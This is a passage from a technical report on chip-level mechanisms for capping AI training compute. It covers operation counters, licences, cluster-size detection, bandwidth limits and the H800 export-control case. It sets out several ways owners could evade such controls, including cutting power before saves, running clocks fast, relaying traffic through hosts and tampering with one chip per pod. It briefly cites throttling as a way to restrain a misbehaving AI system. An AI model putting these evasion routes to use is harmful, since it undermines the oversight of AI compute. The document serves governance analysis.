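Counting clock cycles is cruder, but every AI chip can do it. Multiplying the number of cycles by the most operations the chip can perform per cycle gives an upper limit on its work. The true figure is usually much lower, because chips often wait for data. Pedersen and colleagues report that training jobs on a group of large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20 per cent utilisation over two weeks, against the 35 to 50 per cent that engineers consider healthy. A cycle count for those jobs would have been about five times the true figure. An attacker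 might also try to slow the clock that drives the meter. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks to detect this.

Power is harder to falsify but harder to convert into a number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 and found that it varied by a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy by nearly a factor of two. The chip's owner chooses both the format and the values. The study considered power as a check by an outside inspector and concluded that power alone only weakly constrains the amount of computation. A power meter inside the chip would have the same problem unless the chip also recorded the format.

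A designer can check the operation count against the cycle count and the power draw. The operation count can never exceed the limit that the cycle count implies, and a near-zero count is suspect if the chip has drawn full power for a week. Petrie argues that a failed check has to carry a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the current allowance. These checks would probably catch a disconnected counter, but because the energy per operation varies so much, they would probably miss one that under-reported by a third.

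### What counts as an operation

Designers must define the unit of a compute limit before building it into a chip. The number format makes the largest difference. An H100's peak is about 495 trillion operations per second in TF32, 989 trillion in 16-bit formats and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit formats.

If a cap counts operations equally in every number format, training a given model uses the same allowance in any format, although it takes less time in 8-bit than in 16-bit. If the cap counts busy cycles instead, an owner who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit gets twice as many operations from the same allowance. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a 4-bit format that doubles the operations per cycle again. A cap on cycles would therefore become looser as developers learned to train with less precise numbers.

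The designer of an operation counter must also decide whether to include integer operations. The revoked US order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's threshold covers only floating-point operations. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, twice its 16-bit floating-point rate, and a counter that covers only floating-point operations would record none of them. Kimpson and colleagues do not consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. They may be right today, but a limit built into the circuitry has to work for the life of the chip.

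Recent Nvidia chips can exploit sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern, with two in every group of four numbers. Nvidia's advertised peak speeds often include the skipped operations, which doubles the figures. A designer who took the number of operations per cycle from one of those figures would count twice as many operations for ordinary work as the chip performs.

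A hardware counter also includes work that adds nothing to the finished model. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2 to 3 per cent on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions, but could add more than 50 per cent for small ones. Developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, and when a run crashes, they repeat everything since the last saved copy. The chip counts all this work and any failed experiments, so its total will tend to be higher than the training compute of any model it helped produce.

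Developers' own figures are not a reliable correction. For one job on 288 GPUs, the reported utilisation was 54 per cent, about double the 26 per cent shown by hardware readings. Pedersen and colleagues traced the apparently unintentional error to the training software, which overestimated the size of parts of the model.

### From the count to a refusal

Suppose the maker builds in a lifetime limit of 10^22 operations. The chip could apply it as follows:

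1. Before starting a block of work, such as 10^19 operations, the chip marks the whole block as used in permanent storage and confirms that the mark is there.
2. A fast counter adds up the operations as the arithmetic units perform them.
3. A circuit or a piece of firmware keeps comparing the counter with the size of the block.
4. When the block runs out, the chip marks the next one and continues. If the permanent record has reached the limit, it slows down or stops.

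The chip needs a fast counter to keep up with the arithmetic, and a permanent record because the counter loses its contents when the power goes off. At 10^15 operations per second, a 64-bit counter would overflow in about five hours, so the counter would need more bits or have to count operations in millions.

The permanent record has to be a monotonic counter, which *CRISP* (2024) describes as one that can go up but can't be lowered or reset. These counters are slow to update. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds to increase one that Intel provided with its processors. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs more than 2 × 10^13 operations in that time, so it can't save its total after every operation.

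If the chip recorded each block after finishing it, an owner could cut the power just before every save and never use up the allowance. Recording the block first prevents this, because the owner loses whatever remains of the block when the power goes out. That is unfair to an honest owner with unreliable electricity, but smaller blocks would reduce the loss.

The size of the block depends on how much storage the chip has. Ordinary flash memory has plenty of room, but an owner could copy its contents and restore them later. One-way fuses prevent this, but chips have few to spare. Petrie guesses that an accelerator might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If 100 fuses had to cover 10^22 operations, each would represent 10^20, or about three days of work at 40 per cent utilisation. With 2,000 fuses, each would represent about three and a half hours.

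Writing to some kinds of one-way memory also requires a high voltage from elsewhere on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that an attacker might disable that supply, which is why the chip should confirm that each mark was written before doing any work.

An owner may also try to use the chip without triggering the comparison in step 3. Petrie recommends tying the comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to disable.

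#### Slowing down instead of stopping

A sudden halt could interrupt services that other people depend on, whereas throttling only slows the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes throttling mainly as a way to restrain an AI system that misbehaves. In simulations of an A100, restricting parts of its on-chip memory system to as little as an eighth of normal reduced performance on AI calculations by up to 80 per cent. The changes would require fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond.

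Which operations slow down depends on which part of the memory system the chip restricts. Less cache space slowed the large matrix multiplications with which a language model reads a prompt, but hardly affected the smaller ones with which it writes a reply. Longer cache delays mainly slowed the smaller ones. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so a chip designed to cap training would presumably restrict cache space. Reducing the clock frequency, which GPUs can already do with their power-management circuits, would slow nearly everything.

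Throttling disrupts users less, but it limits how fast the chip runs rather than how many operations it performs in total. After an 80 per cent cut in speed, the remaining work takes five times as long, and the owner can still finish it.

### How long a lifetime cap lasts

A lifetime cap is the simplest way for a chip to limit its total operations, because it needs no clock and no messages. But each chip performs only a small share of a very large computation. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years, such as 8,000 chips running for a year or 32,000 for three months.

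To stop 10,000 of these chips from performing 10^26 operations together, the maker would have to cap each one just below 10^22. Each chip would then reach its cap after less than ten months of use, whether the owner was training a frontier model or forecasting the weather, because the counter records the same operations for both.

Choosing another limit does not help:

| Lifetime cap per chip | Chips that could reach 10^26 FLOP together | Working life of each chip at 40 per cent utilisation |
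|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2,000 | 4 years |

In each row, a chip's working life equals the time the cluster would need to complete the forbidden run. A cap meant to stop a three-month run on a given number of chips has to disable every chip after three months of similar use. Frontier clusters can have more than 100,000 chips, so a cap that would stop them leaves each chip with less than a month of use. A cap that allowed a reasonable life of four years would not stop clusters larger than 2,000 chips.

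An allowance of 10^22 FLOP would last longer on a lightly used chip, about 19 months at 20 per cent utilisation. Faster chips would use it up sooner. Nvidia's GB200, with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, would take under four months at 40 per cent utilisation. Buyers are unlikely to accept either duration for an expensive machine.

### Rate caps and monthly resets

A rate cap limits a chip's speed, so the chip never uses up an allowance of operations. It is also easier to build than a cap on total operations. The maker can leave out some arithmetic units or fix a lower maximum clock frequency, and there is no running total for an owner to reset.

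A large run is still possible under a rate cap if the developer has enough chips and time. Suppose the cap reduces each chip to a tenth of its normal speed. Ten thousand chips would then take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP instead of nine and a half months, but 100,000 capped chips could finish in nine and a half months. The cap raises the run's hardware cost about tenfold, which may deter some developers, but it imposes the same increase on everyone who uses the chips for something harmless.

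A cap that resets would allow short bursts at full speed. Suppose each chip may perform 2 × 10^20 operations a month, roughly a fifth of what it could do at 40 per cent utilisation. An owner could use the allowance in about six days and then wait for the next one. Over a longer period, this works like a rate cap, so 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations after 50 months.

#### Knowing when a month has passed

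The reset requires a measure of time that the owner cannot manipulate. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a typical built-in timer for processors based on the open RISC-V design. The timer counts ticks since the last restart, and firmware with the highest privileges can set it to any value. If a chip relied on such a timer and began a new month at every restart, its owner could renew the allowance by switching the chip off and on.

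The chip therefore has to save the elapsed time as well as the amount of work it has done. If it saves both, and the work count resets after every 30 days of powered time, the owner gains nothing by switching the chip off, because that only delays the next reset. By contrast, an owner who stops the clock on an expiring licence keeps the permission for longer.

To cheat on a monthly reset, the owner has to make the clock run fast or jump forward. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) reports that the owner of a trusted platform module, a common type of security chip, can configure its clock to drift by up to 32.5 per cent from real time. If the clock ran fast by that much, a 30-day period would last less than 23 days, and the owner would get 16 allowances a year instead of 12. Ordinary processors offer even less protection, since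 privileged software, such as the operating system, can change the time counter on an Intel processor (*TriHaRd*, 2025). The flexHEG memo therefore calls for a real-time clock protected by tamper detection.

Powered time may be good enough for resetting the allowance, provided that the timer has this protection. Time spent idle in a switched-on server counts toward the next reset, but six months switched off in a warehouse does not. If the rule has to follow calendar months, the chip needs the battery-backed clock described earlier, or someone has to send it the date.

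A signed date would work quite well for renewing a chip's allowance. The owner can delay the date but can't forge it, and a delay only postpones the next allowance. The chip must accept only dates later than the last one it used. An authority could then publish a single signed date each month for all the world's chips, without learning who owned them or what they were doing. But the date is outside information, and if the authority stopped publishing, every chip would stop once its current allowance ran out.

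### Licences that refill the allowance

A licence lets the authority choose which chips receive another allowance. In January 2024, CNAS suggested that exported AI chips could receive an early version of this licensing through firmware updates, with each chip's operating licence linked to the terms of its export licence. Petrie's offline licensing design, published the same year, shows how this could work on existing hardware.

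Petrie's licence is a small signed file that contains a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its storage and carries out these steps:

1. It checks that the ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
2. It permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again.
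3. It adds the allowance to its meter and starts normal work.
4. It subtracts clock cycles as they pass. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example allows a chip 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second would use these in a little over six days and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^20 16-bit operations in that time. Petrie chose cycles because the aim was to switch chips on or off, which needs only a rough measure of time. A regulator concerned with training compute would have to assume the chip performed the maximum number of operations or use a better counter.

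The meter is erased when the chip loses power, so any unused allowance is lost. Only the licence number needs permanent storage. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Longer licences mean less work for the owner, but revocations take longer to take effect. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting new ones.

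This design could be deployed quickly. In 2024, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment might be possible within a year. The H100's rollback protection implies that it already has some secure permanent storage, though it is unclear how much is free. The design is vulnerable to physical attack, because an attacker who defeats the chip's one firmware check also defeats the licence.

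*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes moving the meter into the thousands of security blocks described in the previous section. Each block holds its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence increases the allowance, and every operation the block permits reduces it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. Because fresh random numbers prevent the reuse of old licences, the basic version needs no permanent record.

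The circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates and makes up most of a block. The blocks take up little of the chip, but they do not count in FLOP. A block that routes data counts routing operations, so a regulator would have to work out how many FLOP each one represents. An attacker might also write programs that use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. The paper recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path.

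Like any new hardware, these blocks would take years to reach most chips. Ansari (April 2026) classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes operation caps and offline licensing in its plan for a global "pause button" on AI training, but acknowledges that not all of its mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need modified hardware.

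In both designs, the chip counts, compares and halts by itself, but the licence is outside information. The licence lets a chip that does harmless work continue beyond its first 10^22 operations, which removes the worst feature of a lifetime cap. A regulator can also reduce later allowances if a training threshold falls, which is impossible with a built-in limit. However, as with any permission, the owner must depend on whoever grants the licence and disclose information to them.

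The licence doesn't help the chip detect a forbidden run. If 10,000 chips each receive a licence for 10^21 operations a month, together they can perform 10^26 operations in ten months without any chip exceeding its licence. To prevent this, the regulator has to find out how many of the chips are working on the same model.

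## Reading cluster size from a chip's links

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data, so a chip's connections might show how many others it is working with. The revoked US order defined clusters partly by their connections. It covered groups of machines in one data centre with a peak above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and, as Ansari notes, networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order counted machines as one cluster if fast links joined them "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines. A chip can measure its direct connections, but most of a large cluster is not directly connected to it.

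### What a chip can measure

An H100 exchanges data with other devices mainly through two types of connection. According to Petrie and Aarne, its NVLink connections to other GPUs run at 900 gigabytes per second, and its PCIe connection to the host computer and the wider network runs at 128 gigabytes per second. The chip can detect which links are active, how fast they run and how much data each carries. If the device at the other end identifies itself, the chip can record its identity too.

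The chip cannot detect what happens beyond the device at the other end of its link. When an H100 sends data to its host, the host may save it to disk, process it or forward it to a thousand other GPUs, and the traffic on the chip's own link looks the same in each case. Similarly, a block of numbers arriving from the host could be a saved model from a disk in the same server or the combined results of another building full of chips.

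The operator's software can reveal much more of the cluster than a single chip's links can. O'Gara and colleagues mention three Nvidia tools that expose a cluster's configuration: NCCL, which coordinates communication between GPUs, UFM, which manages the network, and DCGM, which manages the GPUs. An honest operator could use them to report the number of chips. A rule can't depend on them if the owner is unwilling to comply, because it is unclear whether anyone could stop the owner from cheaply tampering with them. Data centres also have different network layouts and suppliers, and each supplier has its own tools.

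#### A rack and a grid

The number of direct neighbours depends mainly on the network's design. Nvidia and Google connect their chips in very different ways:

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | Google Ironwood TPU pod |
|---|---|---|
| Chips joined by fast links | 72 | Up to 9,216 |
| Layout | Every chip connects to a set of central switches | Three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect |
| Devices at the far end of one chip's fast links | 18 switch chips | 6 other TPUs |
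| Total speed of one chip's fast links, both directions | 1.8 terabytes per second | 1.2 terabytes per second |

In the Nvidia rack, a GPU's fast links all end at switches. The links run at the same speed whether the switches connect the GPU to seven other GPUs or to 71. To determine which GPUs it can reach, the GPU needs addresses from the software that sets up the switches.

A TPU connects directly to neighbouring TPUs, but it doesn't gain neighbours as the grid grows. Every chip has six in a 4×4×4 grid of 64 chips, and six in a full pod of 9,216. A rule that counted directly connected chips would therefore treat the 72-chip rack as a larger cluster than the pod, although the pod has 128 times as many chips.

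#### Does the traffic reveal the number?

The amount of data on a link is a poor guide to cluster size too. In data-parallel training, each chip or group of chips works on different examples, and they then average their gradients, which are the proposed changes to the model's weights. One common method, ring all-reduce, arranges N participants in a ring. If the gradients take up S bytes, each participant sends

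2S(N − 1)/N

bytes per round. With gradients of 10 gigabytes, a chip sends 17.5 gigabytes if there are eight participants and just under 20 if there are 8,000. A thousandfold increase in the size of the ring adds only 14 per cent to each chip's traffic.

The pattern of messages contains more information about cluster size than the total amount of data sent. Ring all-reduce divides the gradients into N pieces, where N is the number of chips in the ring, so a chip could estimate N from the size of each piece. But the owner's software chooses the sizes, and can also arrange the chips in nested groups so that no chip takes part in a large ring.

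### Why the count is only a lower bound

If a chip has identified k others that exchange data with it, the cluster contains at least k + 1 chips. It could contain any larger number, because each of those k may connect to chips that the first one cannot detect. A chip that identifies enough members can therefore establish that a cluster exceeds a rule's size limit, but it can't establish that a cluster is within the limit.

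The chip in the earlier example performs 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. If it is in an ordinary server with seven other chips and counts each as having performed the same number of operations, it can estimate the group's total at 2.8 × 10^22. The estimate would be the same whether those eight chips were the whole cluster or part of a run of 10^26 operations.

Better software would not remove this limit. In *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied what identical processors can find out about their network by exchanging messages. Suppose identical chips in a ring all run the same program and start in the same state. At each step, every chip sends and receives the same messages as every other chip, so they all remain in the same state as each other. A chip in a ring of eight therefore goes through the same states as a chip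 in a ring of 8,000. If the program eventually produces a count of the chips, it produces the same count in both rings, and at least one of those counts is wrong. Google's grid has the same symmetry, since each chip's position looks like every other chip's.

Random numbers help, because chips that draw different numbers are no longer identical. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* (Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh, 1990) shows that processors on a ring of unknown size can use them to find its size with high probability, but that for some sizes any such method has a chance of giving the wrong answer. Roughly speaking, a long ring may by chance contain a stretch where the random numbers repeat as they would if messages were circling a short ring.

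In practice, a small enough chance of error would be acceptable. The more serious problem is that these results assume every processor follows the program and every message arrives, and an owner who wants to hide chips has no reason to allow either.

### What identity keys change

Real accelerators need not be anonymous. An H100's built-in keys distinguish it from every other H100, which removes the symmetry in Angluin's argument. A chip could use such keys to count its peers as follows:

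1. It sends a fresh random number to every device it can reach.
2. Each genuine accelerator signs the number with its private key and returns it with a certificate from the manufacturer.
3. The first chip checks the certificates against the manufacturer's public key and counts the different IDs.
4. Each chip passes the question on to its own neighbours and returns their signed replies, so that the count extends past the direct links.

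If everyone cooperated, a TPU in a full pod could count all 9,216 members this way.

But the replies are outside information, and an owner who can't forge them can still block some of them to make a cluster look smaller. The simplest way is to put an ordinary computer between two groups of accelerators. Each chip in an eight-GPU server queries its seven peers over NVLink and receives seven valid replies. It then sends its gradients over PCIe to the host, which forwards them to another server and returns the average. O'Gara and colleagues describe this route as a way around limits on direct links, with some loss of speed. The host has no accelerator key and never forwards the queries, so each chip counts only eight accelerators even when thousands are training together.

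Identity keys therefore make the lower bound on cluster size precise, but they don't provide an upper bound. To get one, a designer has to make the owner lose something by blocking a device's reply. If a chip refuses to exchange data at high speed with any device that fails to prove its identity, blocking the reply also cuts the high-speed link.

### The fixed set

A fixed set applies this principle to a group of chips chosen in advance. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the maker assembles the chips into a pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and disable themselves if they find one.

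Under this rule, the chip has a list of permitted partners and strictly limits the speed of all its other connections. Without the speed limit, the host could join any number of pods together. Both the list and the limit are local because the maker can build them in and the chip can measure its own traffic. Partners still prove their identity through messages, but an owner who blocks those messages only makes the pod smaller.

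Every chip in the pod must have the same list. Otherwise the limit applies only to each chip's neighbours, not to the whole cluster. With a cap of two partners per chip, an owner can still build a ring of any length, and Google builds pods of 9,216 chips in which each chip has only six direct neighbours. The adjustable cap described earlier has the same weakness, so it limits cluster size only if it also counts the chips that can be reached through other chips.

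Petrie and colleagues would also use cluster size to decide which chips may keep working under the baseline rules described earlier. Those chips would have to verify the maximum speed of their cluster's outgoing connections, to ensure the cluster could not serve as part of a larger one.

#### How large a pod should be

Existing hardware has no single natural cluster size. At 40 per cent utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a GB200 rack about 44 years. A full Ironwood pod, whose chips have a 16-bit peak of about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, would take four and a half months. A fixed set the size of Nvidia's rack would therefore be too small for a frontier run, but one large enough to keep Google's pods intact would allow it.

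Treaty proposals have set much lower thresholds. One would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), that proposal treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are networked to run workloads together, or are connected faster than a set speed. The paper calls the speed condition unenforceable at the time of sale because the buyer chooses the network later. A speed limit built into the chip would make the condition enforceable at sale.

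Computing power may be the wrong measure of a pod. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that thresholds based on it alone favour chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's older A100. Fifty of those chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total instead of 1,280, so they can hold a model three times as large. A maker knows how much memory each chip has and could set the pod's size accordingly.

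#### Repairs and smuggling

Operators of large clusters routinely replace failed chips, but a fixed set cannot include the replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list how to update the set securely as an open question. A careless design would let an owner add replacements for chips that still work and keep using both.

The alternative is to include spare chips from the start. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in a rack like the NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, than in a TPU grid, where a single failure complicates the routes between the remaining chips.

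A fixed set is also easier to defeat than an operation cap if an owner can tamper with a few chips. The owner has to alter every chip whose allowance would run out to evade an operation cap, but altering one chip in each pod may be enough to join pods together. That chip can send out its pod's averaged gradients and bring back the average from all the others. With 12,800 chips in pods of 128, an owner would need to alter only 100 chips. If someone made those changes at the factory, the one-in-a-thousand inspection discussed earlier would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them.

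Ansari rates networking limits inside chips as speculative, the lowest of four feasibility grades. Ansari also found no quantitative study of which networking speeds would prevent frontier training without harming other large computations.

### Encrypted cluster formation

A more flexible way to enforce a list of partners is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and control who receives the keys. Petrie and Aarne set out a procedure for chips with guarantee processors:

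1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, which shows by ID which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the chips to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which approves the connections and may limit their speed or duration. In the other, it looks up the keys in a table stored locally.
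4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys. They may also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the chips can begin work.

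The slower public-key method only distributes the session keys. AES-GCM, a fast cipher that also detects changes to a message, encrypts most of the data. An ordinary computer can still relay the encrypted data but can't read it, average it with other data or replace it with its own.

#### The local key table

The version with an outside authority gives it a record of every cluster and the power to refuse. The local table avoids both. Petrie and Aarne expect that the manufacturer would normally supply the table, as Nvidia already does for customers who check attestations without an internet connection. For rival states, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

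If the table contains only the keys of one pod, the cluster is limited to a fixed set of chips. If it contains the keys of every chip ever made, the procedure keeps outsiders from reading the data but does not limit the cluster's size. The guarantee processors could add a limit by counting the chips on the map and rejecting any map with too many.

That count depends on a statement from the operator, who could show each chip a different map. On a ring of 10,000 chips, the operator could give every chip a map of only three, with itself in the middle. To prevent this, neighbouring chips would have to exchange hashes of their maps and refuse to work together if the hashes differed. The seven steps do not include this check. If the hashes matched for every connected pair, the whole cluster would have the same map. The chips would also have to erase their memory whenever the map changed, or the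 operator could carry results from one small cluster into another.

With these additions, the owner's statement is safe to use even though the chip can't check it directly. If an owner leaves a chip off the map, that chip receives no session key and the owner can't use it.

#### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the cipher needs about 50 operations per byte, or 75 with the check for changes. As a share of an H100's peak 8-bit rate, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take

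(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 per cent

For the slower PCIe connection, the share is about 0.5 per cent. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits would probably do the work more efficiently. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe but would probably need more for NVLink. If makers do not add them, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random identity checks as a weaker substitute.

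Some network switches add up gradients as they pass through, which reduces traffic but requires the switch to read them, so those switches would need their own guarantee processors. Each chip also uses a single session key for all its recipients, because training often involves sending the same data to many chips. An attacker who broke into one chip could use the keys stored there to read other chips' messages or impersonate the senders. Petrie and Aarne would have each sender occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key, which would expose impersonation but not eavesdropping.

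### How slow the outside link has to be

Some data has to leave the pod in readable form, or nobody could use the results. The scheme's strength therefore depends on the limit on how fast that data can leave.

In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a limit on communication speed to make large training about 100 times slower. Such training would still be possible, but they think the slowdown would be a strong deterrent. The method relies on training requiring much more communication than ordinary use. A pod that answers users' questions receives and sends text, which takes up very little space, while a pod that trains with others has to exchange gradients for the entire model.

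Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. The gradients take up 16 bits per parameter, or about 810 gigabytes. Each group has to send and receive that amount for every batch of training examples, and a batch takes 6.2 seconds. The calculation then goes as follows:

| Use of a 128-chip pod | Data rate needed in each direction |
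|---|---|
| Conventional training with other pods | 131 gigabytes per second |
| The same, after a 10,000-fold allowance for low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Reading users' text at full speed | 85 kilobytes per second, incoming |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit per second) |

The proposed limit is about a hundredth of what the low-communication run needs, but it is still enough for text. Scher and Thiergart call their figures illustrative and say the allowance for better training methods is a large source of error.

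They also checked pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. These results are smaller than a full set of gradients, but even a model designed to keep them small could process only 12.5 tokens (word fragments) per second through a 1-megabit link. If compression and other improvements made this 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

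#### The cost to ordinary users

A limit this tight would hinder permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. They also mention separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. If only the outgoing limit were tight, a model could load at full speed, but the pod still could not send gradients fast enough to train with other pods. Getting a newly trained model of that size out of the pod would still take about 75 days. The limit might also prevent a pod from producing images or video, which take up far more space than text.

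#### Equipment or chip

Scher and Thiergart propose putting the limit in the network equipment and having inspectors check it with visits and cameras. This suits chips already in use, and they think it could be ready in under two years. It is not a local rule, however, because the chips take no part in enforcing it. The inspectors must also look for hidden transmitters, since even a link no faster than a 5G phone's could let a pod join a larger run. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

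A limit inside the chip would make the cage unnecessary, because data would have to pass the limit before reaching any transmitter. But each chip can limit only its own traffic. To hold a pod of 128 chips to a total of 125 kilobytes per second, the maker could allow each chip about 1 kilobyte per second or build in a single exit chip with the whole allowance.

A bandwidth limit has a very different effect if it applies to each pod rather than each chip. Ansari reports that a US government request for comments led to a proposal to restrict communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. If that limit applied to a whole pod of 128 chips, conventional training in the Llama example would be about 130 times slower. If it applied to each chip, the pod could exchange 128 gigabytes per second, almost exactly what Meta's run required, so the limit would hardly slow training.

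### A test: the 2022 export controls

Governments have tried a cap on chip-to-chip bandwidth once, though for a different purpose. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced chips to China to limit its access to supercomputing and AI for military use (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). A chip needed a licence if it passed a threshold for processing performance and could transfer data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains that this figure covered all of the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, except its links to memory.

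A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a maker could avoid the requirement by slowing the links alone. Nvidia did this with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400, but with the same peak computing speed in the number formats used for AI.

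The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model on the slower chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which processed 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours, or less than two months. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

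That is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, or about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak. This is within the typical range for large runs on chips with full-speed links, but it somewhat overstates the H800's efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in the faster 8-bit format.

DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several chips and depends on very fast connections. They sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. These measures took effort and some computing power, but they were software changes, which an owner can make after buying the chips.

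The bureau had abandoned the approach by then. In October 2023 it announced a new rule that removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relied instead on total processing performance and on performance density, which relates that performance to chip size. It explained that some chips below the old thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI. The H800's total processing performance is about 15,800, above the new threshold of 4,800, so its slower links no longer exempted it. DeepSeek presumably obtained its chips before the change.

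The same rule included a call for proposals for technical solutions that might exempt chips from the controls. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, responded by recommending a pilot programme.

The H800 is good evidence against moderate bandwidth caps. Cutting the bandwidth of the fastest links by more than half did not prevent efficient training on 2,048 chips, and a rule meant to limit training this way has to account for how skilled engineers can adapt to a known limit. The H800 is much weaker evidence about fixed sets, because nothing in the chip restricted how many other chips it could work with. The cut applied to NVLink, which connected the eight chips inside each server. Between servers, each chip still had a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, as in a standard H100 server, and DeepSeek could add as many servers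 as it could buy. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second on each chip would have been 50 times lower than the bandwidth of that connection. The limit of 1 megabit per second for a pod of 128 chips would have been about 50 million times lower than their combined bandwidth.

The run was also too small to test a frontier threshold, since it used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. With no limit on the number of chips, the same design could in principle have grown to either size.

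## Why one chip cannot total a distributed training run

A chip that cannot count its cluster also cannot work out the size of a run from other local information, such as the programs it receives or the numbers it multiplies. The same chip could receive exactly the same inputs in a small run and in one part of a very large run, so no local rule can distinguish the two.

### Two runs that look the same from inside

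Suppose a company owns one server with eight chips and trains a small model on it for 100 days. Each chip performs 3.5 × 10^21 operations, as in the earlier example, so the run totals 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, far below both legal thresholds.

Now suppose the company owns 10,000 of these servers. The original server starts from the same weights as before, runs the same programs and reads the same text in the same order. The other 9,999 start from those weights too but train on different text. The servers exchange no data for 100 days. The company then copies the 10,000 finished models to an ordinary computer and combines them into one system. Its training has taken 2.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the higher threshold.

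Any chip in the original server begins both runs in the same state and with the same built-in facts. What it does next depends only on that state and the data it receives. Both are the same in the two runs, so the chip is in the same state after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. A rule inside the chip must therefore either stop both the small run and the large one or permit both.

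Computer scientists call two such situations indistinguishable. *Indistinguishability* (Attiya and Ellen, 2014) describes a processor's state as all the knowledge it has about the system. Researchers prove that a problem is unsolvable by showing that the processors cannot get the knowledge they would need.

Angluin's argument about rings of processors, in the previous section, applies only to identical chips, so it fails if each chip has its own serial number. Serial numbers don't affect the argument in this section, because it compares two situations for one chip, which has the same serial number in both.

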